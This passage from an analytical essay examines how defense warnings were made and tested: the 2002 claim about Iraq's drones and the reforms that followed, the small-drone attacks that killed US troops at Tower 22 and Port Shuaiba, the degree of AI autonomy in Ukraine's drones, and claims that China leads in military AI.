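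The agencies that approved the warning had no drone budget to protect either. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and the WMD Commission thought that after the September 11, 2001 attacks they felt obliged to report even fairly unlikely threats. Richard Betts described a similar honest fear of missing something. The Bush administration had a clearer stake because it was asking Congress to authorize a war.

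### How the claim grew

Officials had begun preparing the public case before the senators asked for an estimate. In July 2002, the National Intelligence Council's draft paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) already listed drones among the means of delivery that Iraq was "aggressively pursuing" for chemical and biological agents. The CIA published the final version, usually called the White Paper, under the same title in October.

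Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, said that about 75 senators also heard the drone warning in a classified briefing before the vote, according to *Senator White House Warned of Iraq UAV Attack* (2003). In *New Information on Iraq's Possession of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), Nelson told the Senate that briefers had looked him "straight in the face" and said that Iraq could launch drones from ships to attack cities on the East Coast. Nobody had told him that the agencies disagreed, and he found the claim convincing and voted for the war.

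In his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, President Bush (2002) said Iraq had a "growing fleet" of manned and unmanned aircraft that could spread chemical or biological weapons. At least one CIA analyst had recommended cutting a draft's reference to drones targeting the United States. Secretary of State Colin Powell (2003) then took the case to the United Nations.

| Date | Source | Claim | Air Force dissent mentioned? |
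|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Classified estimate, biological chapter | Drones might be a future way to deliver biological agents | Similar doubt in the text |
| October 2002 | Classified estimate, key judgments | One drone is "probably intended" for biological agents | Yes |
| October 2002 | Public White Paper | "Most analysts" believe this | No |
| Before the October vote | Briefing, as Nelson recalled it | Drones launched from ships could attack East Coast cities | No |
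| October 7, 2002 | Bush | Iraq may be exploring missions against the United States | No |
| February 5, 2003 | Powell | Drones could deliver biological agents to the United States if someone transported them there | No |
| March 2003 | CIA memorandum to the House intelligence chairman | Iraq may have ordered the American maps by accident | Not applicable |

Most of the public statements used words like "could" and "concerned", so they were hard to call false. They described a frightening possibility but left out how little evidence there was that Iraq intended it. In a 2008 report, a Senate committee concluded that officials' statements about the drones generally matched the intelligence but did not convey the disagreements.

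In an estimate issued in January 2003, the agencies no longer treated the software as a sign of intent, only as something that could help program a drone to fly in the United States. By then the other agencies had seen the CIA's information, and the DIA and the Army joined the Air Force in a footnote stating that Iraq had probably wanted a general mapping capability. When Powell spoke to the United Nations the following month, he did not mention the software, but he still raised the possibility of an attack on the United States.

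Powell's best evidence was a test flight on June 27, 2002, in which an Iraqi drone flew 500 kilometers on autopilot around an oval course. Iraq had told the United Nations that its drones had a range of 80 kilometers, and the legal limit was 150. The former head of the Iraqi program later confirmed the flight, according to *The search for WMD*, a chapter of the British inquiry into the war. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment called the drone the only new weapons capability that Powell had clearly demonstrated, and noted that he had given no hard evidence for his figures on chemical weapons.

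The flight showed the drone's range but didn't settle the dispute, which was about its purpose. Boyd pointed out that a reconnaissance aircraft needs range too. Powell left out reports about cameras and surveillance equipment, so independent experts could judge only the evidence he displayed.

### What investigators found

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons after the invasion, examined two small drone programs. The more advanced drone, the Al Musayara-20, was for reconnaissance. A senior Iraqi official told the group that the idea came from the war with Iran, and a military officer explained that many generals had been shot down while scouting by helicopter. The drone recorded video but could not transmit it, so nobody could watch the footage until the drone landed. Its rival, the Al Quds, was for electronic warfare and was still in development when the invasion began.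 An Iraqi official told the group that the designer of the Al Quds had built small versions to test the shape of a larger aircraft and later decided to concentrate on them. UN inspectors saw these small drones in early 2003.

Investigators found no suitable sprayer and no sign that Iraq intended to use either drone for biological agents. Iraqi officials said the American maps had come as part of a package with the autopilots.

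The Air Force was right about the drones' purpose, but its argument from their size was less conclusive than it seemed. Two American scientists who examined abandoned drones in 2003 agreed that there was no room for a weapon, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that both types had enough range and payload to deliver a biological agent. Iraq's purchases and staff were better evidence of what the drones were for. The older programs were also a reasonable cause for suspicion, because the MiG-21 conversion was meant for chemical or biological attack and investigators could not determine whether the L-29 was too.

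### Why Congress did not catch the error

In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported, citing congressional aides who guarded the classified copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the estimate's five-page summary. The summary included the Air Force dissent, but members had to read further to learn that analysts had no information linking the new drones to biological weapons.

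The public had only the White Paper, which omitted the Air Force's objection. Its phrase "most analysts" did not show that the doubters included the leading experts on drones. The White Paper also left out phrases such as "we judge", which turned several assessments into statements of fact, and added that Iraq might use biological weapons against the American homeland. *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, an appendix to an Australian parliamentary report, highlights the words that appear only in the classified version.

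Officials told the Senate committee that they left disagreements between agencies out of public papers because disclosing them could show an adversary which cover stories sounded believable. That risk is real, but they could have said that some experts thought the drones were for reconnaissance, since Iraq could easily have thought of that explanation itself.

Congress had also left itself little time. The agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and senators asked for one only in September, about a month before the vote. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticized the Senate committee for not examining its own oversight in the months before the war. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* reported that the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, an ally of the administration, acknowledged that Congress might not have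 authorized force if it had received correct information.

### Kaufmann's argument and a reply

Kaufmann's 2004 article on the Iraq war tested the theory that open debate protects democracies from inflated threats. In this "marketplace of ideas", journalists, independent experts and opposition politicians should expose weak claims before the country acts on them. Kaufmann argued that the marketplace failed because the administration tied Iraq to the public's fear after September 11, controlled the intelligence agencies and could choose which secrets to release. He also blamed Americans' tendency to trust the president on foreign policy, and the institutions that should have challenged the president but mostly did not.

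The WMD Commission found that the agencies themselves were badly wrong, that other countries' services also believed Iraq had banned weapons, and that no analyst had changed a judgment because of political pressure. If those findings are right, a livelier debate would have spread much the same mistake. Trevor Thrall raised a different objection to the marketplace theory in a 2007 article, arguing that people judge threats largely by their values, so better information would have changed fewer minds than the theory implies.

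The reply is more convincing for Iraq's supposed stocks of chemical and biological weapons, since no agency disputed that they existed. Kaufmann's account fits the drones better because a correct analysis was available inside the government before the vote, but the public did not see it until the administration declassified the key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

The finding about political pressure does not rule out a subtler influence. Analysts who believe a decision has already been made may see little point in disputing details of the evidence. On the eve of Powell's speech, a colleague questioned the source code-named Curveball, who had invented stories about mobile biological laboratories. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied by email that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". He later told the Senate Intelligence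 Committee that nobody had pressured him and that he had got this impression from the newspapers.

### The repairs

The Senate committee's July 2004 report was the first thorough public audit of the drone claim. Staff compared each judgment with the intelligence behind it and asked the agencies for anything that contradicted it. They concluded that the key judgment overstated both the evidence and the analysts' own views, and that the Air Force's dissent described the evidence more accurately.

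In December Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, mainly in response to September 11. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies, a job that had belonged to the head of the CIA. It also required the director to assign people to check the quality of analysis and make sure analysts considered alternatives.

The WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, made 74 recommendations in its March 2005 report, and President Bush accepted most of them. Its members criticized analysts more for failing to tell policymakers how thin their evidence was than for suspecting Iraq. Bush had not authorized them to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

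The new director's office turned several of these lessons into rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in January 2015. The directive sets standards for written analysis, and several of them address mistakes in the drone estimate:

| Problem in the drone estimate | Standard in Directive 203 |
|---|---|
| Readers could not tell how few reports supported the claim | Describe the quality and credibility of sources |
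| "Strongly suggests" hid a second explanation for the software order | Express and explain uncertainty |
| Analysts inferred the mission from Iraq's past | Distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments |
| The main text discussed no other missions | Analyze alternatives |
| The agencies changed their view of the software within months | Explain changes in judgments |

The 2015 version also assigns percentages to words of probability. "Probable" and "likely" mean a 55% to 80% chance, so a reviewer could now ask an analyst who writes "probably intended" why they put the chance above 55%.

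The November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran showed the effect of the new habits. Its public summary explained its probability terms and compared its judgments with those from 2005. The agencies now judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003, which was awkward for an administration that was warning about Iran. But an important qualification was again placed where few people would notice it. A footnote explained that "program" excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, the slowest part of making a bomb, and many readers took the headline to be more reassuring than it was.

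Directive 203 governs intelligence analysis. A president giving a speech, or a general asking Congress for drones, does not have to follow it.

### Scoring forecasts

Standards for good writing do not show whether analysts are usually right. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts with what happened. The analysts covered mainly the Middle East and Africa, and they had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts.

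They measured discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't, and calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Canadian analysts did very well at both, and their forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes. Their main fault was underconfidence, since they were right more often than their probabilities implied. They were more underconfident on difficult forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy.

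The study shows that intelligence analysts can forecast well and that their accuracy can be checked. It is weaker evidence about warnings from a defense department, because the Canadian unit had no weapons to buy and its managers had chosen to use numbers in its forecasts. Alan Barnes had run the unit, so he had some stake in the result, although his coauthor, David Mandel, was a government scientist from outside it.

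An average score can also hide a disastrous mistake. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score, and always answering 50% gives an average of 0.25. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that never happens scores 0.81. Spread over 1,514 forecasts, that error worsens the unit's average by only about 0.0005, even if the forecast helped to start a war.

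The claim about Iraq's drones would have been difficult to score before the invasion, because it concerned a secret intention and had no deadline. The forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015 did not solve this problem, since every question needed a definite answer by a set date. Wohlstetter could check 51 Pentagon forecasts because each one gave numbers and a year. To estimate how often defense officials raise false alarms, researchers would need a similar record of their warnings, including forgotten ones.

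## Small drones, a threat that armed forces were slow to act on, 2014 to 2026

From 2017 on, senior American commanders warned that cheap drones endangered their troops. They were right, but the armed forces were slow to act on the warnings. A drone killed three soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, and another killed six in Kuwait in March 2026. At both sites, soldiers had asked for counter-drone equipment and not received it.

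Most of the drones in this history used little or no AI, so their success is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. Some were remotely piloted, and jamming the radio link could stop them. Others were pre-programmed to fly to coordinates their crews had entered before launch. These needed no radio link to their crews, but they couldn't recognize anything or follow a moving target.

### From Mosul to the Saudi oil plants

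In August 2014 the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, published video of a Syrian air base that it had filmed with a shop-bought drone before capturing the base. By 2016 its fighters were arming such drones, and that October one with a bomb hidden inside killed two Kurdish fighters who were taking it apart. During the battle for Mosul that winter, the group used small quadcopters to drop grenades on Iraqi troops. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2017 that there had been 70 drones in the air within 24 hours, and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped.

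In July 2016, the Pentagon's office for countering improvised bombs asked Congress to let it shift $20 million to the drone problem, a tiny sum by defense standards. Troops received jammers, which suited the threat because Islamic State pilots depended on radio links. The group then lost its territory, and the immediate danger faded before anyone had to find a more general defense.

On September 14, 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants, at Abqaiq and Khurais. Nobody died, but the attack briefly cut Saudi oil production by about half. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed responsibility, while the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran. The Saudis displayed wreckage from what they said were 18 drones and seven missiles. The drones were flying to fixed points, so jamming a pilot's link would not have stopped them.

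Saudi Arabia had received warnings before the attack. In January 2019 United Nations experts on Yemen described a Houthi drone that could fly up to 1,500 kilometers, and in May drones struck pumping stations on a Saudi pipeline. Saudi Arabia had spent heavily on Patriot batteries, which are best at shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Within two weeks of the attack, the Pentagon announced that it would send another Patriot battery and four radars, which were better suited to the drone threat than the Patriots.

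### What Central Command said and what the Pentagon bought

In February 2021 Marine General Kenneth McKenzie, who led American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, called small, cheap drones the "most concerning tactical development" since insurgents in Iraq began using improvised explosive devices. Army Times (2021) reported that his concern extended beyond drones the size of fighter jets, which normal air defenses could handle, to the kind anyone could buy at Costco for $1,000. He said American forces had no dependable defense against these smaller drones. Task & Purpose noted that McKenzie had used the same phrase in written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee the previous March.

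That April, McKenzie told the committee that American forces were operating "without complete air superiority" for the first time since the Korean War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Forces Operating ‘Without Complete Air Superiority’ Due to Small, Armed Drones*. His successor, General Erik Kurilla, also compared Iran's drones to IEDs, the news agency JNS reported.

The comparison with IEDs was useful. Insurgents made IEDs cheaply and by the thousands, while the armored vehicles that protected against them were expensive and took years to arrive, as KVIA, a Texas television station, recounted in 2026. The IED years also left American bases with tall concrete walls, which do little against attacks from above.

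As leader of Central Command, McKenzie had some institutional reason to stress the dangers in the Middle East, because the Pentagon was shifting its attention to China and withdrew several Patriot batteries from the region in 2021. But admitting that American forces lacked full control of the air did not flatter him or the Air Force. His emphasis on shop-bought drones was slightly misplaced, because larger, Iranian-made attack drones caused the worst American losses. His April testimony, which mentioned both small and medium-sized drones, described the danger more accurately.

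The Pentagon responded in November 2019 by putting the Army in charge of countering small drones for all the services, and a joint office opened soon afterwards. But most of the planned spending was for research. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, counted at least $404 million for counter-drone research in fiscal 2021 and at least $83 million for buying equipment. For fiscal 2023, it counted at least $668 million for research and at least $78 million for equipment.

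The argument for waiting was that drones change quickly, so a jammer that works this year may be useless against next year's model. But waiting left commanders with very little equipment to hand out when they needed it.

### Tower 22

Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, housed about 350 troops. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Iran-backed militias attacked American bases in the region more than 150 times in under four months. On January 28, 2024, one of their drones hit the living quarters at Tower 22, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70.

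Military officials first suspected that nobody had detected the drone. *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, by Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, reported the initial assessment a week after the attack. The assessment suggested that the drone had flown too low to be detected, and noted that the base had nothing that could shoot it down.

The Army's full investigation was less forgiving. The Washington Post (2025) obtained part of the report, which runs to more than 4,500 pages, and reconstructed the last hour and a half:

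1. Shortly after 4 a.m., the base received an intelligence report that a militia channel on the app Telegram had discussed a drone attack. The second-in-command told the watch team to "stay vigilant".
2. At 5:31, an unknown object appeared on a screen. The team was watching an American drone come in to land.
3. Nobody judged the object to be a threat or ordered the troops to take cover. Crew members later said that they had seen only objects that looked like birds or seemed too far away to matter.
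4. At 5:35, the drone struck.

The investigators concluded that the attack was most likely preventable. They blamed poor training, an exhausted night crew and confusion about who could raise the alarm, and they criticized the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk". The families heard that four officers faced discipline.

But the base's leaders had asked for help. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters for Army units in the Middle East, had refused a request for a system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. Army Central also refused a request for a radar that could detect drones better. Both requests fit the threat closely, because the base had only electronic defenses, which disable drones or push them off course, and its radars could not tell whether an approaching object was a drone.

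The attack probably needed no AI. Investigators thought the militia might have programmed its drone to arrive while the American drone was landing, which would have required careful observation and timing.

### What AI does in Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine has provided far more evidence about small drones than the attacks in the Middle East, and much of the public argument about AI weapons relies on that evidence. In November 2023 General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's top commander, published an essay asking for more drones and more electronic warfare equipment to break the stalemate. The Pentagon had started its Replicator program that August to buy attack drones, and it added defenses against small drones to the program a year later, after the deaths at Tower 22.

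Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine was damaging or destroying. They attributed this much damage to drones even though they also found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets.

Human pilots flew most of these drones, but software increasingly handled the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a vehicle through the camera and marks it on the screen. The software then looks for the same pattern in each new frame and steers to keep it centered. If jamming or a hill cuts the pilot's link, the drone keeps steering toward the target. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that this automation raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%.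 Success rates depend heavily on jamming, weather and the pilot's skill, and the companies selling the software gain from high figures. Still, armies on both sides have kept buying the software, which suggests that it helps.

This is real AI guidance, but the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because a person has chosen the target. Since 2024 both armies have also flown a simpler alternative, drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect.

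The evidence for software that chooses its own targets is thinner. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency's specialists had found a small computer with an Nvidia processor inside the drone. The processor shows that the drone could run recognition software, but not how often the software picked a target without a person's approval, or how often it was right. Ukraine also wanted stricter controls on Western chips, which gave it a reason to publicize the discovery.

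Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (August 2026) still described the cheap drones in Ukraine and the Middle East as semi-autonomous. Steckler interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, among others, and judged that drones were becoming more autonomous but still needed significant involvement from pilots. It is well established that software can complete an attack a person has begun, but a general who cites Ukraine as proof that machines now routinely choose whom to kill is going beyond the public evidence.

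### Port Shuaiba

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Beynon (2026) reported in *Iran strike was Pentagon’s 1st use of 1-way drones, CENTCOM says* that the American strikes included the Pentagon's first combat use of one-way attack drones, which cost about $35,000 each. The next morning an Iranian drone flew through the tin roof of an Army command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. It killed six soldiers and wounded 35.

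Commanders had moved the soldiers there shortly before the war from Camp Arifjan, a larger and better defended base, to spread out their forces. Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat with constituents among the wounded, collected the reported warnings in a letter to Central Command. According to Baldwin (2026), soldiers had told the *Washington Post* that their own unit assessed the port before the move and found it unsuitable because it lacked defenses against Iranian attack. CBS News had reported that the unit's leaders knew days beforehand of intelligence that Iran would probably strike the port.

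*Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the Army's review, which concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent deaths. The review found that radar had missed the drone and no alarm had sounded. It also stated that every American base in Kuwait had "layered" defenses against missiles and drones. The review is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, and the readable parts recommend no discipline.

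Many of the sworn statements in the review contradict its conclusion, and ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) reports several of them. Soldiers had tried to get a specialized counter-drone system in the days before the attack, and one was told that it was "not a priority" for the port. A unit had asked for overhead cover for the command post, but the materials went elsewhere. The night before the attack, soldiers saw quadcopters hovering over the port, apparently watching how they reacted to alarms, and could not shoot them down. The only American air defense nearby was a Patriot battery more than ten miles away, which was poorly suited to drones.

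An official familiar with the inquiry identified the weapon as a jet-powered Shahed, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). The Shahed is an Iranian attack drone that normally flies to preset coordinates, so an attacker needs no AI to hit a fixed target such as a command post at a port.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, defended the preparations twice. Three days after the attack, he said the Pentagon had pushed "every counter [drone] system possible forward" (ABC News, 2026). That could be true even if the port had none, since the *Post* had reported that the systems were in short supply. In July he told senators that nobody had denied a single request for drone defenses "at any level", a claim that the sworn statements make very hard to believe.

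Army Central, one of the headquarters that ordered the soldiers to the port, also started the investigation, so it had a stake in the findings. An official said the inquiry was meant to establish facts, not to look for wrongdoing. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, complained to Congress and asked for an outside investigation. The soldiers have a stake too, since they are angry at their commanders and want someone held responsible. But their statements are specific, many of the statements agree with each other, and the requests they describe should have left written records that Congress could demand.

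By October the war had killed 19 American personnel and wounded more than 800, according to MPR News' *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership* (2026). These totals can't be read as counts of drone casualties, because the war also involved missiles, and aircraft accidents can also kill people. Fortune (2026) reported that in July the Pentagon moved four deaths from its Iran war count to a new category.

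### How turf can suppress a warning

Friedman's theory predicts that armed services will neglect threats their existing weapons aren't suited to, and small drones are a good example. After the Cold War, the Army disbanded most of its short-range air defense units because it expected the Air Force to control the sky. But the Air Force prepared to fight other aircraft, not quadcopters at treetop height. No powerful group of officers had built careers on shooting down small drones.

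The people who gave the warnings also didn't control most of the money. A regional commander such as McKenzie can ask for equipment, but the Army, Navy and Air Force buy nearly all of it. Officers who run existing programs can weaken a warning without denying it. They can agree that the danger is serious, pay for a study, and rank the new equipment below their own programs in the next budget. Congress then receives a small request, and a legislator who treats its size as a measure of the danger will underestimate the threat.

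GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) documents part of this process in the Navy. Its auditors interviewed more than 200 officials, finished a classified report in March 2025 and published a version of it in June 2026. They found that robotic boats and submarines compete for money with traditional ships, submarines and aircraft carriers, which leaves little for the robots. The Navy budgets by individual type of vessel, so a sensor or piece of software that would help many kinds of robot has no obvious sponsor, because no single program needs it enough to pay for it.

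According to GAO, senior Navy leaders had known for more than a decade that they needed to change how they bought robotic systems. In 2021 they published a plan to organize the work around capabilities instead of vessels, but four years later they had not carried it out. Leaders who supported the change kept moving to other jobs, while the ship programs and their budgets stayed in place. Later in 2025, the Navy combined its robotic programs under one acquisition executive.

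The audit is strong evidence of competition for money, because GAO has no stake in which ships get funded and the Navy agreed with its recommendations. It is weaker evidence that anyone suppressed a warning, because it concerns robots the Navy wanted to buy, not enemy drones it needed to stop. Institutional rivalry also wasn't the only reason for delay. In the defense act for fiscal 2021, Congress restricted purchases of large robotic ships until the Navy had shown that the engines could run for 30 days without maintenance, which was a sensible requirement for ships with no crew to repair them.

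Steckler gives more weight to culture and industry. In his account, decades of military dominance left the United States with fixed habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base, which are hard to change without a threat to the country's survival. A major war would remove most of these barriers, but perhaps too late. Mass production of autonomous drones would require new training and supply arrangements, and replacements for Chinese parts, but those replacements don't yet exist. Steckler wants the Pentagon to move faster, but also warns against deep cuts to its testing offices, since soldiers won't use weapons they don't trust.

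If Steckler is right, giving drones a bigger share of the budget would help less than the turf explanation implies. Even a well-funded office could need motors that no American factory makes.

### Did officials fail to believe the warnings, or fail to buy the equipment?

Defenders of the armed forces can argue that the forces understood the threat but slow acquisition delayed their response, and a lot of evidence supports this. McKenzie called countering drones a top priority in 2021, when the Pentagon already had a joint office for it. Central Command (CENTCOM) held its first counter-drone exercise with Saudi Arabia in 2023, and its fourth involved more than 300 people and 20 systems. In August 2025 Hegseth replaced the joint office with a task force that could buy equipment itself, which implies he saw slow purchasing as a large part of the problem.

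Precautions that hardly depended on the acquisition system offer one test of this view. If slow purchasing was the whole problem, bases without interceptors should still have had roofs, clear orders and soldiers in bunkers.

| Site | What was missing | Reason reported | Did it depend on buying new weapons or sensors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 22 | A system to shoot down drones | Only one available, and troops in the US needed it | Yes |
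| Tower 22 | A better radar | Not reported | Yes |
| Tower 22 | An order to take cover | The crew didn't judge the object to be a threat | No |
| Port Shuaiba | A counter-drone system | "Not a priority"; too few systems | Yes |
| Port Shuaiba | Overhead cover | Another location came first | No |
| Port Shuaiba | Soldiers in bunkers | Someone announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier | No |

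In half of these failures, officials seem to have believed that drones were dangerous in general without expecting one to hit these particular places. They had judged Tower 22 to be at lower risk than other bases. At Port Shuaiba, one soldier told investigators, "We just didn't heavily plan against the drone attack." Slow purchasing can't be blamed for those cases.

A weakness of the test is that people only investigate bases where someone died. Commanders had many sites to protect, and they may have refused similar requests from dozens that Iran never hit. The materials that Port Shuaiba didn't get may have saved lives elsewhere. Judging the decision fairly would require the full list of requests, including those from bases that were unharmed.

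The speed of some other purchases also counts against blaming the acquisition system alone. The one-way drones that American forces used against Iran on February 28 had their first notable field test only about three months earlier. A defense is harder to build than a simple attack drone, because it must work nearly every time against weapons that keep changing. But the Pentagon could evidently buy a cheap weapon quickly when its leaders wanted one. Its spending before 2024 suggests that it took the drone threat seriously enough to study it but not enough to give up much else. Given what had already happened in Mosul, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, the Pentagon underestimated the threat.

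### The signals before the losses

By the end of 2023, before the deaths at Tower 22, several of the seven signals supported the warnings, and observed evidence was the strongest of them. Drones had killed soldiers in Iraq, shut down half of Saudi oil production and destroyed armored vehicles in Ukraine, and investigators had wreckage from all three places. American analysts never had comparable evidence for the missile gap or for Iraq's supposed biological drones.

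McKenzie's main claim was also easy to check, because anyone with a test range could fly a $1,000 drone at a typical base's defenses and see whether they stopped it. The requests from Tower 22 fit the danger well, since a base that can't detect or shoot down drones needs a radar and a weapon that can hit them. The requests were also small and specific, unlike the Air Force's demands for more B-52s in the 1950s.

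Rival institutions broadly agreed, with Special Operations Command, Central Command and the United Nations experts on Yemen reaching similar conclusions from different wars. Experts who dissented mostly disputed the larger claim that drones had revolutionized war. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a 2022 article by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, argued that drones remain vulnerable to good air defenses and had done best against armies that lacked such defenses. That argument is compatible with McKenzie's warning that American troops didn't have a dependable defense.

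Central Command's stake in the warning was mixed, because it stood to gain forces by raising the alarm but was also admitting a weakness. Checking whether the warning had been revised was little help. McKenzie used identical words a year apart, which officials sometimes do when they have stopped looking at the evidence, but attacks were becoming more common and he had no reason to soften his warning.

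Central Command revised its account in 2026. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the command's new leader, told Congress in May that he wanted to "myth-bust on drones" and that Iran was no longer using cheap ones. Cooper also argued that the United States had reversed the cost advantage of Iranian drones, according to the Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones*. Both claims may be true, since more expensive drones and cheaper interceptors would each narrow the cost gap. But Cooper spoke less than three months after the deaths at Port Shuaiba, when Central Command had a reason to be reassuring. Congress could check his claims by asking what each side's drones and interceptors had cost, month by month, and how many drones had got through.

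## Claims that China is ahead in military AI, 2017 to 2026

American officials who have warned since 2017 that China is winning at military AI have had much less evidence than commanders who warned about small drones and could point to wreckage. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish little about what their software can do. So the officials have mostly argued from Chinese plans, contracts and public displays.

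In July 2017 the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of the PLA's thinking about AI published that November, Kania (2017) judged that China was starting to catch up with the United States and that primacy in the technology "could remain contested" between the two countries. Within four years, other Americans were making much stronger claims.

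### From an arms race to a "done deal"

On April 9, 2018, Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told a conference in Washington that "there might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it," according to C4ISRNET's *DoD official* (2018).

Taken literally, this was wrong and easy to check. A year earlier, the Pentagon had started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon official says America must join an arms race in weaponry* reported that the Pentagon wanted more than $93 million for Maven in fiscal 2019. It also wanted $9.39 billion for unmanned systems, a 25% increase, and planned to buy 3,447 new drones, up from 807 in the previous budget. Griffin asked the audience whether human-directed defenses could cope with 103 drones at once, the same number of small drones that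 the Pentagon had released as a swarm from fighter jets in a 2016 test.

Griffin may only have meant that the American effort was too small, a judgment nobody can prove right or wrong. He had an obvious stake in that effort. The Washington Times (2018) reported that month that he was promoting the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a new Pentagon office, to Congress.

Will Roper, who ran the Air Force's purchasing, warned in *Wired* in October 2020 about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". He wrote that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." He gave no measure of who was ahead, so readers cannot check his warning.

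Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission published its 756-page final report in March 2021. Its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within ten years if current trends did not change, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. The Washington Times (2021) reported that they also judged China to be already a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. They set a 2025 deadline for the United States to be "AI-Ready", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021).

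Nicolas Chaillan made the strongest claim. He had resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer in protest at how slowly the military was changing. In October 2021 he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal", according to BusinessLIVE's *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* (2021). Within days he corrected himself in a LinkedIn post, which The Next Web's *China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) reprinted. He denied having said that America had lost, but wrote that it would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up, and that China was leading in AI and cyber "NOW".

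| Source and date | Claim | Could an outsider check it? | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin, April 2018 | The US is not yet in an AI arms race | Yes, at once | Wrong if taken literally |
| Roper, October 2020 | The US is in a digital arms race and could fall behind | No | None possible |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | China is a peer in many areas and leads in some applications | Partly | Plausible, but vague |
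| NSCAI, March 2021 | The US must be "AI-Ready" by 2025 | Partly | Target missed |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | China could lead by about 2031 if trends don't change | Only if trends don't change | Not due |
| Chaillan, October 2021 | China already leads in AI | Yes, for some kinds of AI | Wrong for the best models, unproven for armed forces |
| Chaillan, October 2021 | The US will have no chance in 15 to 20 years | Yes, if "chance" had a definition | Due 2036 to 2041 |

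The 2025 deadline was a target, so missing it doesn't prove that the commission exaggerated. The commission used "AI-Ready" to mean, roughly, that troops would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure to use AI routinely. In 2026 Hegseth still called on the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, and Steckler's August study for the Carnegie Endowment still listed the barriers.

The commission's warning about 2031 will be hard to judge even in 2031, because trends have already changed. American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. If China is behind in 2031, the commissioners can say that the United States heeded their warning, though it did not follow all of their advice. They wanted the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion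 in 2026, as The Debrief reported, but Congress never came close to that.

Chaillan's correction made his claim easier to test. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that analysts once put China 12 to 14 months behind in the most advanced models, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lead in 2021. Chaillan conceded in Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch* that American companies were at the forefront. He complained that the Pentagon didn't use what they made. That claim is more defensible, but it doesn't cover how well the PLA was using Chinese software.

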